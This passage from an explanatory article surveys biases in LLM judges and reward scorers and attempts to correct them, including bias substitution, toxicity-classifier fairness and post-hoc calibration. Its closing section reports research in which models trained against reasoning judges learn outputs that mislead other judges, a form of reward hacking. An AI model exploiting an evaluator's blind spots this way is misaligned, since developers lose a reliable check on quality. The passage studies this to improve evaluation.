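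Answer order was the exception, with no improvement over the control. Chua and colleagues suggest that a swap contains no misleading text that the model can learn to ignore. Length and formatting may be similar, because they are part of the answers the judge has to read. If so, training on misleading statements might carry over to claims about popularity or authorship but not to length. Chua and colleagues did not test whether training on order swaps reduces other biases, but the lack of transfer to answer order is discouraging.

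The experiment used one model from 2023, and a stronger one might generalise differently. Resistance to bias can also depend on the task. In *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a second model read a judge's reasoning and gave the final verdict. GPT-4o was the best reviewer for three biases, including majority opinion, but when the user stated a preference, its review lowered accuracy from 65.5% to 64.0%. When answering alone, Kimi-K2.5 resisted claims about majority opinion best, with 87.5% accuracy, but as a reviewer it reached only 40.0%. Choosing a different reviewer for each bias worked best, but this required knowing in advance which bias was present.

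### New examples of a familiar bias

Training can fail to carry over even to new examples of the same bias. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, studied a classifier that detects toxic comments. It gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. The researchers trained new versions to treat 35 identity terms alike, then measured the gap between predictions when they swapped one term for another. A gap of zero means the term made no difference.

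| Training method | Gap on trained terms | Gap on held-out terms |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.091 |
| Replace every listed term with one placeholder | 0.000 | 0.090 |
| Add copies with other terms | 0.127 | 0.087 |
| Penalise different outputs (strongest penalty) | 0.002 | 0.076 |

Adding copies corresponds to swap augmentation, and the penalty resembles a reward for agreement between two answer orders. The penalty removed almost 99% of the gap on the terms used in training but only 16% on the others. This is partly because the model had learned to treat the listed words almost as synonyms. The average similarity between its internal representations of identity terms rose from 0.25 to 0.87. Wadhwa, Bhambhani and colleagues (2022) also point out in *Fairness for Text Classification Tasks with Identity Information Data Augmentation Methods* that such methods depend heavily on how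 complete the list of terms is.

These were small networks trained on 160,000 Wikipedia comments. A large language model has already learned that the held-out terms are related to the listed ones, so it should generalise better. The result is a warning about what a consistency penalty can do when a model hasn't learned this.

Garg and colleagues also describe changes that a classifier should not ignore. "That's so gay" is more likely to be an insult than "That's so straight", so the two should get different predictions. The strongest penalty nearly eliminated the difference in predictions in such cases too. It caused the classifier to miss 83 toxic comments that the ordinary version had caught, and in 27 of them the identity term contributed to the toxicity.

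Training judges to ignore more features creates the same risk. A citation may be essential in a literature review, even though it is unnecessary in an answer about why ice floats.

### Does suppressing one bias strengthen another?

A judge that can no longer rely on one shortcut may rely more on another. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) cites a result by Li and others that reducing a model's dependence on one shortcut increased its dependence on others. It is unclear whether this happens in judges. Zhou, Huang and colleagues do not publish separate rates for each bias after training, so the average could hide an increase in one of them.

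Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found a related effect when a scorer's output trains another model. They trained a small chatbot to write answers that a Skywork V2 scorer rated highly, subtracting a penalty for length from the score. The answers became shorter but expressed more confidence, and the chatbot answered fewer open factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the shift. Some of the lost accuracy may have come directly from the chatbot having less room to work out an answer.

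The scorer doesn't have to change for this to happen. Suppose it adds 0.8 for each unit of length and 0.4 for each unit of confidence, and longer answers tend to be less confident because they contain more caveats, with a correlation of −0.5. If both features follow a normal distribution with a spread of 1, training shifts the average confidence by an amount proportional to

0.4 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0

The reward for length exactly cancels the effect of the reward for confidence. If the developer removes the reward for length, the shift becomes 0.4. Replacing it with a penalty of 0.8 makes the shift 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. The scorer's reward for confidence was 0.4 throughout, and correcting the length bias only made its effect visible in the chatbot's answers.

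This makes it hard to prove that a correction worked. Lamparth and colleagues show mathematically that a successful correction, a shift to another bias and an overcorrection can all produce the same scores on a fixed set of test answers, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. To tell them apart, a developer has to use the corrected scorer to select new answers or train a model to produce them, then measure the targeted feature and others in those answers. The researchers reviewed 30 published correction methods and found no reports of this evidence for any of them.

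Some biases may also be too closely tied to quality to remove one at a time. Fein and colleagues found the direction in a scorer's activations that separates long answers from short ones, and subtracted the component along it. This method reduced the length bias, and also a bias against expressed uncertainty, with little loss of accuracy on a general benchmark. It did not work well for biases toward flattery or particular models' styles. They suggest that these features correlate with quality and with one another, so correcting one tends to move the bias elsewhere.

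### Correcting biases without naming them

A developer can do without a complete list by using human preferences to find where a judge makes mistakes. *A CaLLM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) describes a method that leaves the judge unchanged and adjusts its confidence afterwards. The method uses pairs that people have labelled to learn which kinds of comparison the judge systematically gets wrong. It represents each pair by the difference between numerical summaries of the two answers, so developers don't have to specify features such as length or style.

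Across five datasets, the method typically reduced the error associated with position by 64%, with length by 60% and with the judge's own model family by 46%, although it had no information about which pairs belonged to which group. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points. Naming the biases reduced the error further, by about a third for length.

This method provides better evidence than any of the training results that unlisted biases can be corrected, and it depends on human preference labels instead of a collection of symmetries. Because it defines bias as a departure from human preferences, it inherits any bias in those labels. It can also miss a bias that its summaries of the answers don't capture, and it is less reliable for rare kinds of comparison.

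### When other models learn from the judge

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained against judges that reason before scoring can learn to produce outputs that mislead other judges too. A benchmark checks only for biases its designers thought of, but training rewards a model for anything that raises its score. A judge may therefore pass every test in the benchmark and still have a weakness that a model finds when trained on its verdicts.
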